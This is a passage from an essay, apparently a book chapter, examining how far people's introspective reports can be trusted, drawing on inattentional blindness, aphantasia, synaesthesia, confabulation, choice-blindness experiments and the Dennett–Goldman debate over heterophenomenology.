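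Better evidence that people under-report comes from sighted people. In inattentional blindness, someone absorbed in a task fails to report an unexpected object in plain view, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes five experiments with more than 25,000 people, each of whom had only one trial in which something unexpected might appear. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side for a fifth of a second. Afterwards, 28.6 per cent said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people were asked to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6 per cent were right, as we would expect if 27 per cent knew the side and the rest guessed at random. In a larger repeat, even the 204 people who were highly confident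 that they had noticed nothing did better than chance.

The researchers also showed some people no surprise object and asked the same question, to find out how readily people say yes. In the last experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted bouncing squares. Of those who saw a display with the shape, 71 per cent said they had noticed something (H, the hit rate). So did about 7.3 per cent of those who saw a display without it (F, the false-alarm rate, slightly adjusted). Signal detection theory separates how well people detect the shape (d′) from how much evidence they demand before saying yes (c):

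d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.55 + 1.45 = 2.0

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ [0.55 − 1.45] = 0.45

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A group with no bias towards yes or no would have a c of 0 and, with the same d′, would have said yes to about 84 per cent of the shapes and 16 per cent of the empty displays. The real group was biased towards no, perhaps because people did not trust a glimpse or did not want to seem inattentive.

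This shows that "I didn't notice anything unusual" is weaker evidence than many researchers had assumed, but not that the people who guessed correctly had experienced the line, since D.B. guessed correctly too. The results are also averages over thousands of people, so they don't show who had a glimpse. The virtual-reality study is less open to doubts about participants' denials, because its experimenters asked specifically about colour, then showed participants the grey edges and asked again.

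### Echoes and mental images

Schwitzgebel's case against introspection covers hearing as well as vision. In 2000, he and the psychologist Michael Gordon argued that most of us are wrong about our own hearing. People can learn a good deal about a silent object from the way it reflects sound, but they generally suppose that they cannot hear where it is.

Some blind people can sense a wall or post ahead, an ability known as "facial vision", and many of them said they felt it as a pressure on the face. Michael Supa, Milton Cotzin and Karl Dallenbach tested this at Cornell in 1944 with two blind people and two blindfolded sighted people, who walked towards a wall and stopped when they detected it. They could still detect the wall with their faces covered, but not with their ears plugged.

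The experiment shows that the blind walkers were mistaken about which sense was warning them, but this is a mistake about a cause, and Dennett never gave subjects special authority over causes. The echoes may really have produced a feeling of pressure on the face, so the walkers' reports of that feeling may have been accurate. For sighted people who say they hear no echoes, the result could equally mean that the brain uses echoes without producing any experience of them. Schwitzgebel also has to claim that echoes affect how things sound to us, which is plausible but harder to test.

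Schwitzgebel asks readers to picture the front of their house. Can they keep the chimney and the front door vivid at the same time? Do the outer parts have any colour before they think of giving them one? Many people find that they cannot say, and Bayne considers this one of the most significant challenges to the view that introspection can be trusted. He replies with a suggestion from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy that mental images keep changing with the purpose for which we form them. You might imagine a house you want to buy quite differently from one you are about to repair, so someone who observes their images accurately but has no particular purpose in mind would give unsteady answers. But Schwitzgebel also argues that people who report vivid imagery do hardly any better at the tasks that imagery ought to help with. Bayne finds this plausible, and suspects that some disagreements about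 how rich images are come from mistakes.

It would be reasonable to doubt people who say they have no mental images, because they might have the same images as everyone else and describe them differently. Francis Galton came across such people in 1880, including scientists who had taken "the mind's eye" for a figure of speech. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named the condition aphantasia in 2015.

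In 2022 Lachlan Kay, Joel Pearson and colleagues tested reports of mental imagery by measuring pupils, which narrow in bright light. They found that most people's pupils also narrow when they imagine something bright, and narrow more on trials when they call the image vivid. They compared 42 people from the general population with 18 who reported aphantasia, a lack of visual imagery. The pupils of the people with aphantasia reacted normally to real brightness but showed no significant reaction to imagined brightness. Their pupils did widen when they were asked to imagine more shapes, as pupils do during mental effort, so they were apparently trying. Few people know that pupils react to imagined brightness, and the reaction is hard to fake, so it is unlikely that participants were just producing the result they thought the researchers wanted. The findings support the aphantasia group's reports,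 and the link between pupil size and vividness suggests that other people's reports of imagery are somewhat accurate too.

In a 2025 brain-imaging study by Shuai Chang and colleagues, researchers could tell what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine from activity in their early visual cortex, although this activity did not resemble the activity of seeing the same thing in the way it did in other people. The finding does not contradict the reports, because a person who says "I see nothing when I try" is not claiming that her visual cortex is inactive.

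### Letters with colours

Some people with synaesthesia say that each letter or digit has its own colour, even when the ink is black. Psychologists first tested whether their answers stayed the same over time. In 1993 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues asked synaesthetes what colour they experienced for each item on a long list, then asked again a year later without warning. About 92 per cent of the answers matched. For people without synaesthesia, about 38 per cent matched after only a week. This makes it very unlikely that synaesthetes invent the colours on the spot, but a person could remember that A goes with red without experiencing red when they see the letter.

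Vilayanur Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard devised a harder test in 2001. They showed people a page of black 5s with a few black 2s among them, and the 2s formed a shape such as a triangle. The triangle should be easier to see for someone to whom 2s look red and 5s look green. Two synaesthetes were better at naming the shape than people without synaesthesia, and a good memory for colours would hardly have helped them.

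The effect shrank when researchers tested more people. In 2009 Nicolas Rothen and Beat Meier compared 13 synaesthetes with a matched group and found no significant advantage in visual search, though the synaesthetes were slightly ahead. In 2010 Jamie Ward and colleagues gave 36 synaesthetes a version of the hidden-shape test. They did better than the comparison group, but much worse than people do when the digits are actually printed in colour. Many reported seeing colours on only some of the digits or on none, and they tended to do better when they saw colours on more of them.

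The synaesthetes' reports hold up better than the theory that their colours work like ink. The colours seem to need attention, so someone who has not yet attended to a 2 may see no red that would help them find it. "The 2 is red" may be close to literally true of how it looks to some synaesthetes and an apt metaphor for a strong association in others. We cannot distinguish these cases from the visual search results.

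### Where introspection is secure

Bayne objects that Schwitzgebel argues from the hard cases, such as emotions and images, to introspection in general. Schwitzgebel grants that some facts about visual experience are too obvious to get wrong, so one could just as well argue from those. Bayne adds that if a mismatch between a report and a person's abilities counts against the report, a match has to count in its favour. Most everyday reports do match. For example, someone who says the view through her binoculars is blurred adjusts the focus until she says it is sharp.

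Bayne suggests that a judgement about experience is safer when it is "scaffolded", meaning that the person is also inclined to make a matching judgement about the world. If you judge that you are experiencing a red tomato, you are normally also ready to say that there is a red tomato in front of you, and you can use the second judgement to check the first. If you only imagine a tomato, your judgement about the experience is "freestanding", because you have no matching judgement about the world to check it against. Bayne notes that many of the least secure judgements are freestanding.

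Schwitzgebel's examples of emotion and imagery fit this pattern, but the clinical cases and the tests of unusual people fit it less well. The patient with Anton's syndrome says that he sees a tie and would also say that there is a tie in front of him. His judgement is scaffolded, but it is still mistaken because he is wrong about the tie. The synaesthete knows that the 2 is printed in black, so her judgement that it looks red is freestanding, yet she gives the same colour a year later. People with aphantasia also have nothing in the outside world to check their reports against, but their pupil responses support those reports.

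## Testing what people say about their reasons

The blind walkers who thought they could feel a wall on their faces were wrong about which sense was warning them. People make similar claims about causes whenever they say why they bought a coat or came to dislike a new colleague. A psychologist can test such a claim by secretly arranging the cause of someone's behavior and then asking them to explain it.

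### Four pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported two surveys in which shoppers judged the quality of clothes displayed in a row. In one, 378 people compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Both groups favoured whatever was furthest to the right, and the second group chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost.

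None of the shoppers mentioned the position of the clothes when interviewers asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard or were talking to a lunatic. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the clothes. They guessed that position mattered because shoppers put off choosing until they have seen the later items.

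A shopper who said she chose the last pair because it was sheerer would be wrong about the stockings, but it may have seemed sheerer to her, and that may be why she picked it. If its position made it seem sheerer, then both its position and its apparent sheerness caused her choice, and she knew about only one of them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that people who cite the stockings as evidence against introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. This is a good defence of the reasons shoppers gave, but not of their denials that position affected them. A shopper can't tell from a single choice what she would have chosen if the row had been in a different order, so the shoppers should have said they didn't know.

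Some shoppers may have denied that position influenced them only to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson admit. Others were probably right, since about a quarter would have chosen the right-hand pair even if position had no effect. The survey gives no way to tell these shoppers from the ones who were influenced.

### Asking people who weren't there

Nisbett and Wilson also wanted to know where people get their reasons from. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long application from someone who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers gave the applicant four ratings, then said how each of these five factors had affected each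 rating.

Other women, whom Nisbett and Wilson call observers, never saw the application and only said how such details would affect their opinion of someone. The table gives correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' explanations and observers' guesses | Readers' explanations and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
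| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers explained their judgements much as the observers did, and they were accurate only about intelligence, where the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same everyday theories about what influences people. It is a common belief that good academic results make someone seem intelligent, and in this case the belief was correct. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

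The experiment applied this sensible standard crudely. Each correlation compares just five pairs of averages, one for each detail, so a figure like 0.14 is very uncertain. Averaging also hides what individuals knew. If the spilled coffee put one reader off and endeared the applicant to another, both could have said so correctly, but the two effects would cancel out in the averages. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers had some access to how they had reached their judgements.

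Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. That choice could have biased their results, but they were no better than their subjects at predicting which factors would have an effect. In one study, 86 per cent of people who read a passage about a baby's messy crib said it made an extract from a John Updike novel more moving, but removing the passage made no detectable difference.

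They also concede that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate, since they questioned people seconds or minutes afterwards and had not trained them to attend to their own thinking. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon were much more optimistic. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes their 1984 view that verbal reports should again be used as a rich source of data, in combination with other evidence.

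### A hemisphere that explains what the other one did

Researchers can be surer of the true cause in a single case when they study split-brain patients. These are people whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Whatever appears to the left of where a person is looking goes to the right hemisphere, but in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. So if an experimenter flashes a picture on the left, too briefly for the patient to look directly at it, the picture reaches a hemisphere that cannot talk about it. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* describes how the patient typically says he saw nothing, yet his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, points to a related object.

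The American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga asked patients to explain such actions. In his best-known case, from the 1970s, he showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to the right. The patient chose matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* describes a patient whose right hemisphere could read. When the experimenter showed it the command "stand up", the patient stood. Asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

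The experimenter knew why the man had stood up, because he had given the command. The man's speaking hemisphere had no access to the command, but it did have access to the fact that he was now standing, and people often stand up to stretch. He showed no sign of recognising his answer as a guess, so this is a clear case of confabulation.

Gazzaniga attributes these invented reasons to the "interpreter", a system in the left hemisphere that continually makes sense of what the person does, and he thinks everyone has one. The weak part of his argument is the generalisation from these patients to everyone else, because the patients' speaking hemisphere lacks a source of information that other people's still has. The patients show that a person can invent a reason and believe it, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

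Researchers also disagree about how divided the patients are. *Split-Brain* points out that decades of research rest on a relatively small group, and that surgeons cut only the corpus callosum in some of them and further connections in others. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could say, or signal with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, although they could not compare shapes on opposite sides. Pinto's group concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness. Gazzaniga's side replied that one hemisphere can pick up cues from what the other makes the body do. *Hemispheric disparity theory* sets out the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true:

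- each person has one mind, which one integrated brain produces
- cutting the connections produces two separate conscious experiences
- the experience of split-brain patients, as they report it and as others observe it, is largely unified

Whether the patient is one conscious subject or two affects what the confabulations show. If the man who stood up is a single subject, he was wrong about his own reason. If the operation left two subjects, the one that read the command may have known why the body stood up, and the other was explaining an action it had not performed. An investigator who follows Dennett would have trouble even compiling the patient's beliefs. When the left hand points to a shovel but the spoken report is "I saw nothing", the investigator has two conflicting reports. He could attribute contradictory beliefs to one person, or describe two heterophenomenological worlds.

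### Photographs that change hands

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people with intact brains to give reasons for choices they had not made. At Lund University in Sweden, they showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

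Leaving out two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, there were 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13 per cent) at once. The experimenters later asked whether anything had seemed odd, then described the trick and let people pick out the photographs they thought had changed. Including these later detections, participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. They noticed more when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have spotted such a swap, much like the students who overestimated how well they would notice changes in a photograph.

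Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between those explanations and the rest. Some explanations fitted only the swapped-in face, such as praise for a woman's dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde. Others fitted only the original choice. One man holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her for her smile. He had apparently remembered his real reason without noticing that it did not apply to the photograph. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", would have suited either woman, so they are not evidence either way.

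Participants may also have treated "Why did you choose her?" as a question about what was attractive in the face in front of them. Someone who admires the dark hair may be describing her present opinion accurately. She is wrong that it explains the choice she made a few seconds earlier, but someone she had no reason to distrust misled her about which face she chose. Nobody had lied to the stocking shoppers about what they chose, so deception does not explain their mistakes.

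### Guided recall

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, repeated the experiment with 30 French students and the Lund photographs. After two of the three swaps, they asked the usual question. After the other swap, they left the photograph face down and interviewed the participant for 17 to 45 minutes.

The interviewer began by asking the participant to hear the original question again in her mind and to picture the two photographs as she had first seen them. He then took her through the choice in stages with questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "What do you look at first?" He never asked why she had chosen the face, because that question invites people to justify themselves. If she started to generalise about her taste in faces, he brought her back to this one choice. She turned over the photograph only after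 this questioning.

Participants detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 per cent) after a guided interview, compared with 16 of 48 (33 per cent) without one. (The researchers give the number of guided trials as 24 in one place.) Participants recognised the wrong face immediately in 32 per cent of guided trials and 10 per cent of the others. In the guided trials they waited much longer to see the photograph, so we would expect them to remember the faces less well.

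The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues defended this by saying that he gave no hints about the faces, and that the purpose of the interview was to help people detect the truth. Transcripts would show whether he described a face, but not whether his manner suggested that something would be wrong with the card. The researchers could easily have had someone else perform the trick.

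A bigger problem is that participants could notice the wrong photograph by remembering the face, without remembering their reasons, and half an hour of picturing the face ought to help them remember it. The guided participants also gave longer descriptions of how they had decided, averaging 2,900 words against 208 for the unguided ones. Some said that they had laid one face over the other in their minds, like tracing paper. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that these descriptions are reliable because the participants remembered the faces reliably. But someone could remember both faces perfectly and still invent an account of how they compared them. The researchers suggest comparing such descriptions with recordings of eye movements, which would be a much better test. The study does show convincingly that people who fail to notice a swap often still have the memory they would need to notice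 it.

### What later studies of swaps found

Other researchers have since found choice blindness in several kinds of decision, though detection rates vary widely. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5 per cent of the changes that experimenters had made to their ratings. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, a study of eyewitness identifications, people noticed 18.9 per cent of the changes immediately and 60.9 per cent at some point. The second figure includes people who said only in retrospect that they had noticed, when it is easier to believe that one had.

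The participants in *Self-delivered misinformation* marked their answers to statements on a scale, and the experimenters secretly moved three of the marks. When discussing their answers, participants corrected 61 per cent of the altered ones, but most did not suspect the experimenters. Those who made corrections said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. They had noticed that the answer was wrong but explained the error falsely. Their explanation was still reasonable, since people misread questionnaires far more often than experimenters alter the answers.

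People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* measured participants' pupils as well as their behaviour, and found evidence that many who receive the wrong outcome are not blind to it. It notes that others may accept the new outcome because they only weakly remember their original choice. Someone who detects the swap but politely explains the new outcome anyway is complying with the experimenter rather than confabulating. The proportion of unreported swaps therefore overstates how often people are fooled, though nobody has established by how much. Vogel writes in a Lund dissertation that very little is known about the mechanisms of choice blindness or how it leads to confabulation.

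### When people know how they chose

In all these experiments, the experimenter arranged a cause that the subject was unlikely to suspect. Morris, Carlson and colleagues studied more ordinary reasons in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). People made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, with each option described in a table of nine features such as size and kitchen quality. Afterwards they said how much each feature had mattered, and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as basing the choice on a single feature.

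The researchers worked out from the choices what people had actually done. In the standard model, a person gives each feature a weight, multiplies it by how well the home scores on that feature, and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while Home B scores 0.4 and 0.9:

Home A: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715

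Home B: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.48

This person takes Home A. Someone who uses the shortcut of counting both features equally scores A at 1.1 and B at 1.3, and so takes Home B. From a person's 100 choices, a computer can find the weights and shortcuts that fit that person best. Only 40 per cent of people fitted the standard model, which is a problem for earlier studies that assumed everyone used it.

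People's reported weights matched the fitted ones closely, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations fell only slightly when these people were excluded. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants correctly reported the whole combination of short cuts they had or had not used, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The scientists' average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

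To apply Nisbett and Wilson's standard, Morris and colleagues recruited observers, showed each one all of a single participant's choices, and paid them more for accurate answers. The observers did fairly well, but the participants did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Unlike the readers of the job application, the participants evidently knew something about their own decisions that an outsider could not work out.

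That extra knowledge need not have come from introspection. A man who knows that he hates small rooms could work out that size must have mattered to him, and an observer would not know this about him. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Their task was also rather favourable to self-knowledge, since a table listed every relevant feature and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. It did not test whether they would have noticed if a home's position on the screen had affected their choice.

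These results are compatible with the stocking survey. People can know which considerations they weighed without knowing everything that influenced them. For example, you can know that you cared mostly about size and still not know that something trivial made one home look bigger.

### How an inference comes to feel like a memory

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments best illustrates their explanation of false reasons. They had 81 students memorise word pairs, including "ocean–moon", and then asked them questions such as to name a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. On average, pairs like this doubled the proportion who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers.

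1. **The act.** A student says "Tide". Learning "ocean–moon" made this more likely.
2. **The missing cause.** He remembers the pair, but nothing in his memory connects it with his answer.
3. **The inference.** Asked why he said it, he looks for something that would normally make a person say "Tide". It is the best-known detergent, or his mother uses it.
4. **The feeling of insight.** The reason comes quickly and fits what he knows, so he takes himself to be remembering why he said it.

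The pairs doubled the rate of expected answers, so about half of the students who gave one would have done so anyway, and their reasons may have been correct. The theory allows for this, because a person who infers a plausible cause will often be right, as the readers were about intelligence, but for the same reason that an observer would be. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked that his six worst enemies were not there.

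The third step is fairly well supported, because it explains why observers who were not there give the same reasons, and why split-brain patients can explain actions whose causes they could not have known. The fourth step has much less support. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people mistake knowing an intermediate result of their thinking for knowing the process that produced it. An acquaintance of theirs, asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, said that he had first thought of his uncle's surname. He probably had, but this didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's name. People also seldom discover their mistakes. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some stress to blame, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can say that he was exhausted.

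Nisbett and Wilson listed the conditions under which people feel certain of their reasons. Their account is plausible, but they supported it by introspection, writing "we appeal to introspection to support this view". They added that the idea was testable.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers applies the third step much more widely. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) sets out his theory that we interpret ourselves to learn what we think, in much the same way as we interpret other people. The main difference is that we have extra evidence about ourselves, such as inner speech and visual imagery. If he is right, the man at the party may have to infer even his own belief that he enjoyed himself. But the theory requires people to have some access to the inner speech and imagery they interpret, so even Carruthers does not treat everything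 in the mind as a guess.

### Pain and colour

Nisbett and Wilson similarly took it for granted that people know their current sensations and what they are attending to, and denied only that people can observe the processes that produce their judgements. Unlike "My tooth hurts", "I chose it because it was sheerer" is a causal claim, and to check it we would have to know what the shopper would have done if the stockings had seemed different. In at least some experiments, an observer with a few general theories about people can guess a stranger's reasons about as well as the stranger can, but the observer could not guess from those theories that the stranger's tooth hurts.

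The catalogue's entries for the woman with the two drawings therefore need to be treated differently from each other. When she says she knew the answer because she turned the shape, she is explaining how she reached a judgement, and she may have inferred that explanation, as the students did when they explained "Tide". When she says the shape looked greyish, she is describing how it seemed. She could be wrong about that too, but the studies with the stockings and the swapped photographs give us little reason to think so. Patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but say they can see, are more relevant evidence that such descriptions can be wrong, though these patients have brain damage.

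Nisbett and Wilson cite one experiment that involves pain. In 1969 Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to repeat it. They told some that the research was important and others that the experimenter was mostly just curious. The people given the poor reason learned faster the second time, and their skin's electrical response to the shocks was weaker, supposedly because they had justified their decision by deciding that the shocks were not so bad. Yet they did not say that the shocks hurt significantly less.

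Nisbett and Wilson count this as a failure to report a change in one's own state. But the shocks may have hurt the people who took them for a poor reason just as much, and those people may only have reacted less. With the stockings, researchers could show that position mattered by counting which pair people chose, whatever anyone said about it. They can't use a weaker skin response in the same way to show that someone is in less pain, because they have to rely on what people say about their pain to find out how skin response and pain are related.

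## How far to trust the subject

Pain researchers have to begin by believing at least some of the people who say that something hurts. Goldman (1997), in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, argued that scientists who study consciousness regularly rely on such introspective reports. If so, Dennett's investigator, who records the reports and suspends judgement, departs from normal scientific practice. Philosophers have traditionally held that scientific evidence must come from methods that different investigators can use and agree on. Introspection seems to fail that test, and Goldman proposed dropping the test. He also rejected the weaker demand that someone first show publicly that introspection is reliable.

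### Believing people by default

Dennett's standard counterexample was mental rotation. In their 2001 email debate, Goldman replied that he had never said scientists believe everything a subject reports. They do not ask a subject how her brain parses a sentence, and would give her opinion no special weight if she offered one. They do trust her on other questions, such as whether she is seeing anything. Goldman admitted that he had not worked out exactly which questions belong in which group, and knew of nobody who had.

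His best example was blindsight. A patient says that he sees nothing in part of his visual field, and researchers conclude that this is true. Without that conclusion, they would know only that he can point at lights. Dennett answered that researchers cannot just take the patient's word, because there would be nothing to study if they decided that these patients were pretending or had hysterical blindness, a loss of sight with a psychological cause.

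Goldman then asked whether researchers didn't at least give the report "prima facie credence", which means believing it unless they find evidence against it. He said we treat our own eyes and memories the same way, and nobody calls that agnosticism. Dennett replied, "Of course—otherwise they wouldn't even consider investigating them." He maintained that this was still a kind of agnosticism, like that of anthropologists who first record what local people say about the healing powers of plants, whether or not it is true, and investigate the plants later.

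Dennett conceded less here than it seems. An anthropologist may think it worth testing whether a leaf cures fever while privately expecting that it doesn't. Goldman needs the anthropologist to believe in the cure until somebody refutes it. Researchers did come to believe D.B., the blindsight patient, in this stronger way, but they had more than his word. They also knew that his operation ought to affect his sight on the left.

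Goldman and Dennett also disagreed about what a scientist concludes when he believes a subject's report. Suppose someone says that one of two equal lines looks longer. Goldman thought the scientist concludes that she is in a certain visual state, which makes her believe that the line looks longer. Dennett thought the scientist need only conclude that she judges it to look longer. Goldman objected that a person with déjà vu can feel that he has been in a room before while knowing that he hasn't, so the feeling can't be a belief. Dennett called the feeling a strong temptation to judge that one has been there, which a person who knows better resists. Goldman accepted that feelings tend to produce beliefs, but thought something about the feeling itself explains why. Dennett was content to leave this open, since the research could go on either way.

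### Looking for an experiment that divides the two sides

Velmans's critical phenomenology makes Goldman's default an explicit rule. Scientists take a report as a guide to the subject's experience unless they have specific reasons to doubt it. In a reply on his website, Chalmers endorsed this rule as a middle way between uncritical acceptance and neutrality. Dennett said that a long correspondence with Velmans had not shown him what difference the rule made. He challenged Velmans and Chalmers to describe an experiment that critical phenomenology permits and heterophenomenology forbids.

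Chalmers conceded that his view and Dennett's fit the same experiments. Whenever he calls a report a guide to experience, he wrote, Dennett can call it a third-person datum, and vice versa. He said they differ in how they interpret the results, and he claimed that most scientists interpret them his way. As evidence he cited psychologists' debate over unconscious perception. Some of them judge whether a person consciously saw a word by asking her, and others by testing whether she can tell it from another word. Chalmers takes them to be arguing about which measure is the better guide to conscious perception. If there were no experience for the measures to be guides to, he argued, the debate would have little content, because all anyone could say is that some brain states let people report things and others let them tell things apart.

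Dennett protested that he too leaves such questions open for a theory to settle, as he did with the masked word "cold". This is fair, but it brings him closer to Chalmers. If a theory could show that a subject consciously saw a word she denies seeing, then her denial was already evidence, though misleading, about something besides her beliefs.

Velmans thought he had met the challenge with research on pain. Between 1966 and 1998, the medical database Medline listed over 148,000 publications on pain and its relief. Researchers measure pain by asking people to rate it in words or numbers, mark a point on a line, or fill in a questionnaire. As late as 2005, they had no valid physiological measure.

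A heterophenomenologist could run any of these studies, however. She would give half the patients aspirin and the other half a dummy pill, ask everyone to rate their pain from 0 to 10, and try to explain why the ratings fell further in the aspirin group. A new drug might lower the ratings only by making patients eager to please the doctor, and investigators on both sides would take the same precautions to rule this out. Neutrality becomes harder after the trial, when a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug has to act on how likely she thinks it is to make people hurt less.

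Velmans's other example was the work of Francisco Varela's group in Paris, in which both subjects and experimenters believed they were doing systematic first-person research. In the 2001 emails, Velmans conceded that redescribing these studies in Dennett's terms might not be completely impossible, but said the result would be less elegant. That objection is about wording and doesn't meet Dennett's request for an experiment that he would have to forbid.

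Dennett won his challenge, but it was a poor test of the two policies, because they can allow exactly the same evidence and still require different amounts of it to reach a conclusion.

### The subject as a measuring instrument

In a 2007 book with the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, Schwitzgebel wrote that he did not much care whether their method was "first-person" or "third-person", since the important question is when, and how far, people's reports of their experience are trustworthy. Piccinini (2010), in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, quotes the passage and agrees that this is the important question, but he thinks the two sides of that dispute would behave differently once a study was under way.

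Hurlburt's method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, is a good test case because it depends so heavily on one person's word about moments that nobody else witnessed and that will never recur. The subject carries a beeper that goes off at random during the day, and at each beep she writes down what she was experiencing just before it. The next day an investigator interviews her to get details and correct apparent mistakes.

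Piccinini calls a method public if different investigators can apply it to the same question and get the same data. His example of a private method is a set of instructions for seeing people's auras, which tell you to stare at the middle of someone's forehead until a coloured halo appears around them. Some people say that it works, but most who try it see nothing. If science allowed private methods, we would have to trust the few who report seeing auras and accept that auras exist. An astronomer who is the only witness of an event in the sky still uses a public method, because other trained observers would have recorded the event if they had been looking.

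Although only one person can observe each experience, Piccinini argues that scientists can treat the subject as an instrument that measures its own states. Her report is like the reading on a dial, which any number of scientists can read, and they can check the instrument in the usual ways. Goldman counted the private event itself as a piece of evidence, in a passage that Piccinini quotes in the discussion under *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*. Piccinini replies that this mistakenly gives the subject the scientist's role of observer. Ludwig and Michel (2019) likewise compare introspection to a scientific apparatus that gives researchers publicly available measurements of a subject's mental states.

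Piccinini illustrates a practical difference with a subject who contradicts herself. Suppose the woman with the two drawings says the shape turned clockwise, and ten minutes later says it turned anticlockwise. According to Piccinini, Goldman allows outsiders to reject introspective data only when the subject contradicts herself, so they would have to discard both statements. Piccinini thinks one statement is probably more accurate than the other. He would question her further, look for independent evidence, such as which way she twisted her hand, and run more trials. Hurlburt told him that subjects in beeper studies often contradict themselves, so a researcher who discarded every contradiction would lose a lot of information.

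This counts against Goldman, but hardly against Dennett, who would also keep asking questions. Dennett complained in 2007 that Piccinini had called him an agnostic who rejects introspective reports as evidence, and had then accurately described how heterophenomenologists use them. The complaint is mostly justified, but Piccinini would use the reports differently. An engineer with a new thermometer finds out how far off it tends to be and then uses it to measure temperatures, rather than just recording what it displays. Piccinini similarly wants investigators to replace agnosticism with the most plausible assumptions about what they can learn from a report.

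Dennett treats a button press as the expression of a belief, but Piccinini, in *Some Questions on Heterophenomenology*, doubts that a person who has pressed a button hundreds of times in a detection experiment forms a belief before each press. She may simply react. The comparison with instruments removes this small difficulty. An instrument can give useful readings without having beliefs, so the investigator does not need to know whether she forms one.

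Researchers seem to work roughly this way. *The overlooked ubiquity of first-person experience in the cognitive sciences*, a review of methods, found that investigators still use reports of experience in many kinds of experiment, including some that don't mention experience. The reports ranged from button presses to unstructured interviews, and in all the studies the subjects were "acting as sensors". This supports Goldman's claim that scientists rely on reports, but not his claim that nobody needs to check them.

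### What a "yes" is worth

Signal detection theory gives one way to check this kind of instrument. Suppose an experimenter flashes a very faint light on half of the trials and asks after every trial whether the subject saw it. The theory assumes that every trial leaves her with some amount of evidence for a light. The amount varies at random, even on trials without a light, because eyes and brains are noisy. The amounts on trials without a light form a bell curve, and those on trials with a light form the same curve shifted to the right.

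The sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c, that researchers calculated for inattentional blindness are both distances on this picture. Her d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. Her c is how far above the point halfway between the peaks the evidence has to be before she says "seen". If Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x, then

chance of "seen" when there is a light = Φ(d′/2 − c)

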